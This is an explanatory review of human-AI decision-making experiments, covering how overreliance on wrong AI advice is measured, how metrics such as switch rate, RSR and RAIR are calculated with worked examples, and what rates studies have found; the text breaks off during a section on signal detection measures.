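# How often people accept wrong AI advice: overreliance rates in human-AI decision-making experiments

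## How the experiments work and what counts as overreliance

Overreliance on AI means accepting a wrong recommendation from it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have measured it in controlled experiments since about 2019. Participants, mostly members of the public paid a few dollars to take part online, make a series of decisions with advice from a model. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong, and the overreliance rate is the share of those that participants accept. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct recommendation, is called underreliance.

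Many institutions use AI on the understanding that a person makes the final decision. Some American courts, for example, give judges a computed risk score for a defendant but leave the release decision to them. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for human oversight turn users into "the last line of defense against AI failures". An overreliance rate is an estimate of how often users accept AI advice when it is wrong.

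### One trial from start to finish

In a typical experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. Next to the photograph, they saw the ingredients the AI had recognized and its top four substitutes for the one highest in carbohydrate. Each substitute came with an explanation of why the model recommended it, in the form of estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavor. Participants then gave a final answer, which the researchers scored against a best answer they had worked out beforehand.

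The researchers wrote the AI recommendations themselves rather than using a real model. Participants worked through two blocks of 13 meals. The first meal in each block was for practice, and three of the other 12 came with wrong advice. The wrong advice overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing the one with the second most, which was a low-carbohydrate food.

A participant who follows wrong advice has overrelied. One who rejects it may find the right answer or make some other mistake, and Buçinca and colleagues counted these outcomes separately. They also gave some participants the same meals with no AI. On the meals where the AI's advice was wrong, these unaided participants identified the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who immediately saw the wrong recommendation and its explanation. The advice clearly made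 participants less accurate, but it can't be blamed for every error, since people working without it were wrong about half the time.

### Participants and tasks

Researchers usually recruit through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, or Prolific, a similar platform for research studies. Judges and doctors are expensive and hard to reach, and an experiment that compares several interfaces needs a lot of people. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* had about 309 participants on average. Online platforms can supply that many people quickly. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which is about attitudes to risk and not AI advice, recruited 420 people through Prolific in one day in September 2026 and paid them an average of $18 an hour.

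Some online workers click through a task without reading it, so researchers add attention checks and comprehension quizzes and drop the people who fail. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and removed 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Published rates therefore tend to leave out the least attentive participants.

The task has to suit people without training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answer Law School Admission Test questions, which require logic but no special knowledge. Other researchers invent a task, such as choosing medicines for aliens. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe that invented tasks are easy for lay people and let researchers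 exclude confounding factors, but that the results may not carry over to real applications.

A task's difficulty probably matters more than its subject. Most experiments in the survey used problems where a model can find patterns that people miss, such as predicting who will reoffend, because advice can help people there. Participants may have little reason to reject a recommendation on such problems, whether it is right or wrong, and Lai and colleagues warn that a difficult task may raise reliance in general. A high overreliance rate is much less surprising on a task people cannot do unaided than on one they can.

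### Where the wrong advice comes from

Some researchers train a real model and show participants its predictions, including whatever errors it makes. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, did this with a classifier that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. This method produces few errors to study when the model is accurate. Their classifier was right 87% of the time and each participant judged 20 reviews, so the average participant saw only two or three wrong predictions.

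Researchers can simulate the AI by writing the recommendations themselves, a method called "Wizard of Oz". This lets them decide how often the advice is wrong and in what way. Buçinca and colleagues gave this control as their reason for not training a model. Simulated advice is less realistic, though, because real models behave in complicated ways that are hard to fake. Bansal and colleagues compromised by using real models but selecting cases so that the model was about as accurate as the people it advised.

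### When the advice appears

In a concurrent design, the advice appears together with the case. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, put a model's verdict next to each movie review and asked for one final answer, positive or negative. In a sequential design, people answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants in one group estimated the risk for each of 50 criminal defendants, saw the algorithm's estimate for that defendant, and then kept or changed their own.

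The sequential design yields more information. If a participant's only answer matches wrong advice, nobody can tell whether the advice swayed them or whether they would have made the same mistake alone. Recording a first answer separates these cases, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did so. (They chose studies that measured whether people can tell good advice from bad, and several such measures need a first answer, so the share may be lower in the field as a whole.)

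But asking for a first answer also changes the behavior under study, because people have to think about the case to give one. Buçinca and colleagues used the procedure as a cognitive forcing function, their term for an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Rates from sequential and concurrent experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

### Where the experiments came from

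Research on overreliance predates modern machine learning. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and rejecting automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

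In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying simulated scenarios in airline-type cockpits. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, or a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The commission error is the earlier concept closest to what researchers now call overreliance.

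In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors with 80 students and a simulated flight task. About half the students had an automated aid that prompted them through most of 100 events but gave six wrong instructions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

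The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught every wrong instruction by checking a gauge. People often have no such check when a model makes a prediction about a person or a text, and it was less clear whether they would notice its mistakes. Two experiments presented at the same conference in January 2019 examined this question.

In the first, Lai and Tan had Mechanical Turk workers decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When they saw the model's verdict and a statement that it was about 87% accurate, they were right 74.6% of the time, well short of the model. They followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones in all five versions of the interface that showed a verdict, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. This is weak evidence that people could spot the model's errors.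 *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a new analysis of the data.

The other experiment, in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), dealt with release before trial. Each of 554 workers read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to be arrested or miss a court date if released. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the outcomes were on record. Workers who saw a model's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and their opinion of its accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy. Later that year, Green and Chen extended the work to loan applications in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* and found that people did not rely less on the model where it performed worse. Their participants were laypeople, and Green and Chen caution against treating the results as evidence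 about judges or loan officers.

### Complementary performance

One argument for combining a person with a model is that each will catch some of the other's mistakes. If that happens, their joint accuracy is higher than either reaches alone, which is called complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues went through earlier experiments that had tested the value of explanations and did not find it in any of the comparisons they tabulated. Four of these used plain accuracy as the measure:

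| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Deceptive hotel reviews (a later experiment) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each of these experiments, a participant who accepted every recommendation would have done better than the average participant did, despite having an overreliance rate of 100%. The rate describes how well people check wrong advice and leaves out what they gain from correct advice. A sensible policy can therefore produce a high rate if the model is much better than the person. When Bansal and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to that of an average participant, however, people working with the model did better than either alone on all three tasks.

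### Reliance and trust

Some of the early papers did not distinguish trust from reliance. Lai and Tan, for instance, used "trust" to mean the share of verdicts that people followed. Lee and See had already argued for separating the terms. In their account, trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something, while reliance is a behavior. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, because workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it.

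Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), cite Lai and Tan as an example of confusing trust with reliance. They recommend measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behavior. The two measures often disagree, as *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes of several studies it surveys. Buçinca and colleagues had participants rate their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. Participants who gave higher ratings more often followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, but ratings did not correlate significantly with following wrong advice on the complete answer.

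Skitka's results also support this. The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. People can evidently doubt a system and still accept its errors, so a survey of their trust is a poor substitute for a record of their decisions.

### Why risk analysts are interested

Analysts of safety-critical work estimate how likely each step in a process is to fail, including the steps people carry out. A human error probability is the probability that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. When a person has to check an AI system's advice, the analyst needs to know how often the advice is wrong and how often the person accepts wrong advice. Test data on the model can provide the first rate, and the overreliance experiments seem to provide the second. In Skitka's flight task, for example,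 there were six wrong instructions in 100 events and people accepted 65% of them, which came to about four errors per 100 events.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* cites cases in which such errors led to harm ranging from false legal accusations to death. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared prescribing with and without computerized alerts. It found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%.

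## How an overreliance rate is calculated

An analyst estimating how many errors get past the person checking an AI system needs a single figure for how often people accept wrong advice. But researchers can calculate several figures from the same answers, depending on which trials they count, and these can differ widely.

Suppose participants answer first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. The advice is wrong in 100 trials. The first answer matches the advice in 30 of these, is right in 60, and is a different wrong answer in the remaining 10. Participants switch to the advice in 12 of the 60 trials and 3 of the 10, and keep their first answer in all the others.

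The raw acceptance rate is the simplest measure. It counts every final answer that matches the wrong advice:

Raw acceptance rate = final answers matching the advice / trials with wrong advice = (30 + 12 + 3) / 100 = 45%

This includes 30 trials in which the advice changed nothing. The switch rate leaves them out and covers only trials in which the person first disagreed with the advice:

Switch rate = changes to the advice / first answers that differed from it = (12 + 3) / (60 + 10) = 21%

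Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is narrower still. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed it as a measure of how well people hold on to a right answer when the advice is wrong:

RSR = right first answers kept / right first answers followed by wrong advice = 48 / 60 = 80%

Schemmer and colleagues exclude trials in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice because, if the answer never changes, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. They also see an ethical difference between a person misled into a mistake by the advice and one who could not have solved the case alone.

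The exclusions have a cost. An RSR of 80% sounds reassuring, but almost half of the wrong recommendations in the example still became final answers. RSR also misses the three trials in which a participant exchanged one wrong answer for another. That could matter a great deal if, say, one wrong dose is harmless and the other is fatal. (With only two options this cannot happen. Any answer that differs from wrong advice is then right, and the switch rate is simply 100% minus RSR.)

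Finally, researchers can compare people who have advice with people who don't. In the example, 30% of first answers and 45% of final answers matched the wrong advice, an increase of 15 percentage points over the unaided baseline. The change can also be measured by accuracy, which fell 12 points, from 60% to 48%.

### What each design can yield

Researchers can calculate all of these measures from a sequential design, in which participants answer before and after seeing the advice. In a concurrent design, participants answer only once, so researchers can calculate the raw acceptance rate but not the switch rate or RSR. They can also calculate the change from the baseline if a separate group works through the same cases without AI.

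| Measure | Value in the example | Concurrent design | Sequential design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Switch rate, wrong advice | 21% | No | Yes |
| RSR | 80% | No | Yes |
| Change from unaided baseline | 15 points | Only with a separate unaided group | Yes, from the first answers |

The comparison with a separate group gives only a net figure. If wrong advice misleads some people but prompts others to correct a mistake, the two effects partly cancel out, and the researcher cannot tell how many people the advice misled and how many it helped.

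Some researchers still prefer the concurrent design. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions nobody records an independent judgment before the AI gives its own. They sort all trials into four groups by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed or overrode it. The raw acceptance rate is the number of wrong recommendations that people followed, divided by the total number of wrong recommendations.

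Schoeffer and colleagues use this division to show why accuracy cannot replace a measure of reliance. If the model is right in 70 of 100 trials of a two-option task, a person who accepts every recommendation is also right 70 times. A second person who accepts 60 of the 70 correct recommendations and 20 of the 30 wrong ones is right 70 times too, because 10 justified overrides offset 10 unjustified ones. Their raw rates of accepting wrong recommendations are 100% and 67%.

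*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) treats a first answer as essential for measuring how far advice sways people. The experiment also shows a practical weakness of RSR: it can rest on very few trials. Each participant judged eight hotel reviews under each of three kinds of pressure, and the advice was wrong for four of the eight. People get about 55% of such reviews right unaided, so a participant's RSR under one kind of pressure depends on about two trials. An individual score of 0% or 100% therefore means little, although an average over 300 participants can still be informative.

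Researchers might be able to calculate RSR without asking participants for a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each participant's first answer with a model trained on the answers of people who worked without advice. They regard this as an approximation. They also regard the sequential design as one, because solving a case first may change how a person reacts to the advice.

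### Why the rate for correct advice matters too

A person can score perfectly on RSR by ignoring the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure for correct advice, relative AI reliance or RAIR. Suppose the example also includes 100 trials with correct advice. The first answer is right in 70 of them and wrong in 30, and participants switch to the advice in 12 of the 30:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to correct advice / wrong first answers followed by correct advice = 12 / 30 = 40%

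Someone who ignores all advice has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, and someone who always follows it has the reverse. Testing whether people can tell good advice from bad therefore requires comparing how often they switch to each. In the example, they switch to correct advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 21% of the time, so they have some ability to do this.

This comparison suggests a different interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who saw no explanations had an RSR of about 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people were good at recognizing wrong advice. But there were only two options, so an RSR of about 72% means that people switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time. Their RAIR was 30%, so they switched almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. This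 suggests that they were attached to their first answers rather than good at spotting errors.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. Reporting only one of these results would make the explanations look like either a success or a failure.

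*Beyond AI advice* treats the problem as one of signal detection, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Following correct advice is a hit, and following wrong advice is a false alarm. If a person alone is right with probability p and the model with probability m, the accuracy of the two together is:

Joint accuracy = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − p)m × hit rate

The terms cover cases in which both are right, cases in which only the person is right and rejects the advice, and cases in which only the model is right and the person takes the advice. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, with a false alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 50%. Joint accuracy is 56% + 11.2% + 12% = 79.2%. The person resists four-fifths of the wrong advice that could have misled them, and the pair still does slightly worse than the model alone, because the person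 also rejects half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. (Multiplying the probabilities assumes that person and model make their mistakes independently. If they tend to fail on the same cases, joint accuracy will be different.)

According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person advised by a model does better than the model alone if RSR times the number of cases in which only the person is right exceeds (1 − RAIR) times the number in which only the model is right. Here the person rightly overrides the model in 11.2 cases per 100 and wrongly overrides it in 12, so the person does slightly worse than the model.

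### Agreement by chance

A participant who ignores the advice and guesses will match it half the time if there are two equally likely options, and a quarter of the time if there are four. If a task has two options and people have no idea of the answer, a raw acceptance rate of 50% may therefore mean that the advice had no effect. The same rate would be strong evidence of influence in the experiment with photographs of meals, where participants chose from about ten ingredients.

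Many experiments use tasks that people can barely do. Haduong and Smith chose hotel reviews partly because unaided performance is close to chance, so participants' knowledge and skill would not confound the results. Such tasks make it easier to isolate the influence of the advice, but the raw overreliance rate is nearly impossible to interpret without a baseline.

Dividing one by the number of options gives only a rough baseline, because people rarely choose each wrong answer equally often. In the worked example, 40 of the 100 first answers were wrong. If the task had four options and those 40 were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, about 13 would have matched the advice, but 30 did. The same cases are often hard for both people and models, and both may make the same mistake, so measuring how often unaided people give the advised wrong answer is better than calculating it.

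Guessing can also affect RSR. A participant who guesses and never changes an answer has an RSR of 100%. If there are two options, a participant who guesses again after seeing the advice has an RSR of about 50%. Neither knows anything about the task, so the difference reflects only their willingness to change answers.

With many options, rejecting wrong advice is much easier than finding the right answer. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help. Both always know whether the AI is right and follow its advice only when it is, so by the usual definition both rely on it almost perfectly. Yet Avery and the AI together are right 82% of the time, and Blake and the AI only 55%, because Avery more often finds the right answer after rejecting the advice. Fok and Weld conclude that joint performance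 is a better goal than appropriate reliance.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies followed what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten followed the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also includes the first decision. The other two followed the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

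The views classify the same behavior differently. When the advice is wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
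| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

This scheme records whether an answer was right, not whether it matched the advice. The distinction matters only when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects wrong advice but gives a different wrong answer still counts as overrelying under the traditional view. The worked example has seven such trials, and including them would raise the rate from 45% to 52%.

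Studies that share a view of overreliance may still divide by different totals. One formula in the review counts the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides by all trials in which the person and the AI first disagreed, including trials with correct advice. In the worked example, there are 70 disagreements over wrong advice and 30 over correct advice, so the rate is 12 such changes out of 100 disagreements, or 12%. A reader who compares that with a raw acceptance rate of 45% from another paper might think the interfaces were very different, even though people behaved the same way.

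Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, reported by 16 of the 22 studies. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight underreliance, which Raees and Papangelis think the field has somewhat neglected. Eight studies also reported an agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's, and eight reported a switch fraction that pools correct and wrong advice. In the worked example, the agreement fraction is 64% and the pooled switch fraction is 27%. Neither can be used to estimate how often people accept wrong advice, because both mostly reflect how often the model is right.

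Researchers still publish separate results for correct and wrong advice. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode wrong advice in about 40% of trials.

Numerical estimates need another approach because people can move part of the way toward the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. Someone who first puts a defendant's risk of re-arrest at 40%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice measures influence, and a high value is bad only if the advice was worse than the first estimate.

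### The objection to judging reliance by outcomes

The measures described so far assume that people should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this assumption is unsound. People have to decide before they know whether the advice is right, so they can only judge whether the model or their own answer is more likely to be right, and a sensible decision can still turn out to be wrong.

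They also point to a contradiction. People who receive a model's advice commonly do worse than the model alone, which suggests that they underrelied on it. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition of overreliance to the same kind of data, they often find that accepting wrong advice was the main source of error, and conclude that people overrelied.

Another criticism is that the usual definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice equally, whether the person's own judgment was far more likely to be right than the model's or only about as likely. Accepting the advice was clearly a bad choice only in the first case.

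Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

Reliance level = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

The reliance level is the switch rate over correct and wrong advice together, or 27% in the worked example. Whether it is too high or too low depends on the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees both recommendations and the case, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given that information, and chooses the one with the higher expected score. The ideal decision-maker's expected score is called the rational benchmark. People overrely if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and underrely if it is lower.

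In another invented example, a person and a model disagree on 100 cases with two possible answers. In each of the 60 routine cases, the model has an 80% chance of being right and the person has a 20% chance. In each of the 40 unusual cases, the model has a 30% chance and the person has a 70% chance. The details of a case show which kind it is. The person accepts the model's answer in 55 routine cases and 15 unusual ones.

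| Strategy | Routine cases accepted | Unusual cases accepted | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always accept the model's answer | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Rational benchmark | 60 | 0 | 76 |
| Best possible use of 70 acceptances | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| The person | 55 | 15 | 67 |

The better of the two fixed strategies gets 60 answers right, a score Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. The benchmark is 76, so choosing case by case can add at most 16 right answers. The person gains 7 of these and misses the other 9 for two separate reasons.

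Reliance loss comes from accepting the model's answer too often or too rarely overall. The person accepts 70 answers, while the ideal decision-maker accepts 60 and can expect 76 right answers. Someone who accepts 70 can expect at most 72 right answers, even by choosing the best cases, so the reliance loss is (76 − 72) / 16, or 25% of the possible gain. Discrimination loss comes from accepting the model's answer in the wrong cases. The person achieved 67 right answers instead of 72, so the discrimination loss is (72 − 67) / 16, or 31% of the possible gain.

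Telling people how accurate the model is may correct a general tendency to follow it too often or too rarely, which is measured as reliance loss. It may do little for people who follow the model about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, which is measured as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law-test data of Bansal and colleagues and found that discrimination loss was the larger problem. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, participants who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

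The example also shows that even an ideal decision-maker can have an overreliance rate above zero. The model is wrong in 40 of the 100 disagreements, 12 of them routine cases and 28 unusual. The ideal decision-maker accepts the model's answer in every routine case, including those 12, and so has a switch rate of 30% for wrong advice. The person's rate is 54%, and only the 24-point difference reflects poor judgment.

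In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the model was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the baseline. Participants had little to gain by rejecting any of its advice, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

Guo and colleagues' framework allows only a choice between the person's answer and the model's, so it cannot account for someone who sees the advice and thinks of a third answer. It also requires the person's answer from before they saw the advice. And the benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because there are no repeated cases from which to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. For their main results, they used an upper bound that treats the frequencies in the experimental data as the true probabilities. The ideal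 decision-maker then in effect knows which answer is right, which is very close to the hindsight they object to. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions.

### Whether participants could have known better

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast has not made a mistake just because it stays dry.

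One paper describes an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book flights, using a model that predicts delays. Participants know that the model is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction. Those who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But the researchers do not tell participants how common delays are. The confidence figure is the model's chance of being right about flights with the same features, averaged over predictions of delay and of no delay, and a model can be more reliable when it predicts a delay than when it predicts none. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out how likely a delay is, so there is no standard for judging the participants' choices wrong.

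Hullman and colleagues checked how common the problem was in 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those ten did so in only some versions of the experiment. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored participants' answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay them. Participants who earn a flat fee, for example, have no stated reason to prefer one kind of error to another.

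This standard is demanding, and it is more reasonable when participants can check the advice. Students in Skitka's flight simulation could, so a rational student would have followed none of the wrong instructions. Similarly, someone who can solve a logic problem can reject a wrong answer without knowing how often the model fails. A participant who accepts a wrong prediction about whether a stranger will be re-arrested is much harder to fault.

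Hullman and colleagues also accept that experiments can show cause and effect without meeting their standard. If researchers randomly assign people to two interfaces and one group accepts more wrong advice, the interface caused the difference, but the researchers cannot conclude that people decided badly.

### What a risk analyst can use

A risk analyst needs to know how often a wrong recommendation will become a wrong decision. The raw acceptance rate estimates that probability whether or not people deserve blame for accepting the advice, which is what most of this dispute is about. If the model in the worked example is wrong in 5% of cases, people will end up with its wrong answer in 5% × 45%, or about 2.3 of every 100 decisions.

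The analyst needs the change from the baseline to find out how many of these errors the advice caused. In the example, the change is 15 points, so the advice caused about 0.8 of the 2.3 errors. People would have given the same wrong answer without the advice in the rest.

Overreliance may also account for only a small share of total errors, in which case an analyst who used only the overreliance rate would miss most of them. Participants in the example reject 18% of correct advice. If the model is right 95% of the time, they make about 17 errors per 100 decisions by rejecting correct advice and 2.3 by accepting wrong advice. Without the model, the same people would make about 31 errors.

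The switch rate is useful when the people in the experiment differ from those the analyst has in mind. If people whose first answer matches the advice keep it, the raw rate has two parts:

Raw acceptance rate = share already giving the advised wrong answer + share not giving it × switch rate

The raw acceptance rate for the participants in the example is 30% + 70% × 21%, or about 45%. Suppose trained operators would make the same mistake unaided in only 5% of cases but were just as likely to switch. Their raw acceptance rate would be 5% + 95% × 21%, or about 25%. An analyst cannot make this adjustment if the experiment reports only the raw rate. Even with the switch rate, the analyst has to assume that operators switch as readily as novices.

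## Rates found across tasks and studies

Published figures for how often people accept wrong AI advice range from about 20% to more than 70%. Much of the spread comes from the choice of measure and task, though participants also resisted bad advice better in some experiments than in others.

### Early experiments with a bare recommendation

Lai and Tan tested the simplest kind of advice, a recommendation with no explanation and no statement of the model's accuracy, in one version of their hotel-review experiment. In this version, 80 Mechanical Turk workers saw only the model's verdict, "genuine" or "deceptive", next to each review. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for workers without the model. Had they followed every verdict, they would have been right 87% of the time.

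Workers who saw only the AI's verdict accepted at most about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts. If they had followed correct and wrong verdicts equally often, their accuracy of 61.9% would mean that they followed 66% of each. They followed correct verdicts somewhat more often, so they must have followed less than 66% of the wrong ones.

Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised the rate at which workers followed wrong verdicts. Another 80 workers saw the verdict with these highlights. They followed 78.7% of all verdicts and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of the correct verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made workers follow the model more often than showing the verdict alone, but the increase was smaller.

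Lai and Tan also told some workers that the model was about 87% accurate and others that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Workers followed it a little less as the stated accuracy fell. Even those told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, followed it more than workers who saw no figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". An overreliance rate therefore depends partly on what researchers say about the model and how they phrase it.

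In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), 531 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. Each worker first judged 14 offenders without a model and learned the true outcome each time, then judged 25 more with a model's risk estimate, such as 40%, and no feedback. For every offender, workers gave their own risk estimate and a yes-or-no prediction. The model was correct about 66% of the time, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of re-arrest.

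About half the workers saw the model's estimate immediately. The other 271 answered first and could then revise, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. When their first answer differed from the model's, they switched to its prediction 49.8% of the time if it predicted re-arrest and 14.8% of the time if it did not. They switched in about 18% of all disagreements. Most disagreements were about offenders the model predicted would not be re-arrested, because workers predicted re-arrest about twice as often as the model did.

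The workers' own risk estimates moved much more, on average 37% of the way to the model's estimates. An estimate can fall from 80% to 60% without changing a prediction of re-arrest, and workers often predicted re-arrest even when they put the risk below 50%. Fogliato and colleagues think workers might have switched their predictions more often if they had also seen a yes-or-no prediction from the model.

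The 18% switch rate combines correct and wrong advice, but the raw acceptance rate for wrong advice can be calculated from other figures in the paper. Per 100 cases, on average, the final answers of workers who answered first were right in 57.6, the model was right in 66.3, and the two agreed in 65.4. Because there were only two options, they agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong. Both were therefore right in about 44.6 cases and wrong in about 20.8. The model was wrong in 33.7 cases, so workers ended up with its wrong answer in about 62% of them.

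That sounds like heavy overreliance, but the same calculation for the workers' first answers gives 57%. They already shared most of the model's mistakes before they saw its estimate, and the advice added only four or five percentage points. Workers who saw the estimate immediately also ended up at about 62%, so in this experiment it made no difference whether people answered first. (They spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, and some may have paid little attention to the profile or the advice.)

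### A pooled analysis of ten datasets

Because one experiment's results may be peculiar to its task, Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. These include data from Lai and Tan on hotel reviews, from Fogliato and colleagues on re-arrest predictions, and from Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews. In the other datasets, people judged whether news headlines were true, whether videos were deepfakes, and what kind of lesion appeared in a skin image or colonoscopy video. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on the headlines to 87% on the hotel reviews.

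Four of the ten datasets come from 129 dermatologists and 21 endoscopists. These doctors were about 12% of the participants but made 30% of the decisions, so the pooled results do not reflect laypeople alone.

Berger and colleagues followed Guo and colleagues in calculating how often people took advice using only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, which were about a third of the total. When the person was right and the AI wrong, people kept their correct answer 80% of the time and switched to the wrong advice the other 20%. When the AI was right and the person wrong, people took its advice only 34% of the time.

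People lost far more correct answers by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. On average, out of every 100 cases, only the AI was right in about 21 and only the person was right in about 13. People rejected the AI's correct advice in about 14 of those 21 cases, but gave up their own right answer in only two or three of the 13.

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible reasons for this: people may be unable to tell correct advice from wrong, or they may be reluctant to take any advice. The two quantities are:

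Discrimination (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

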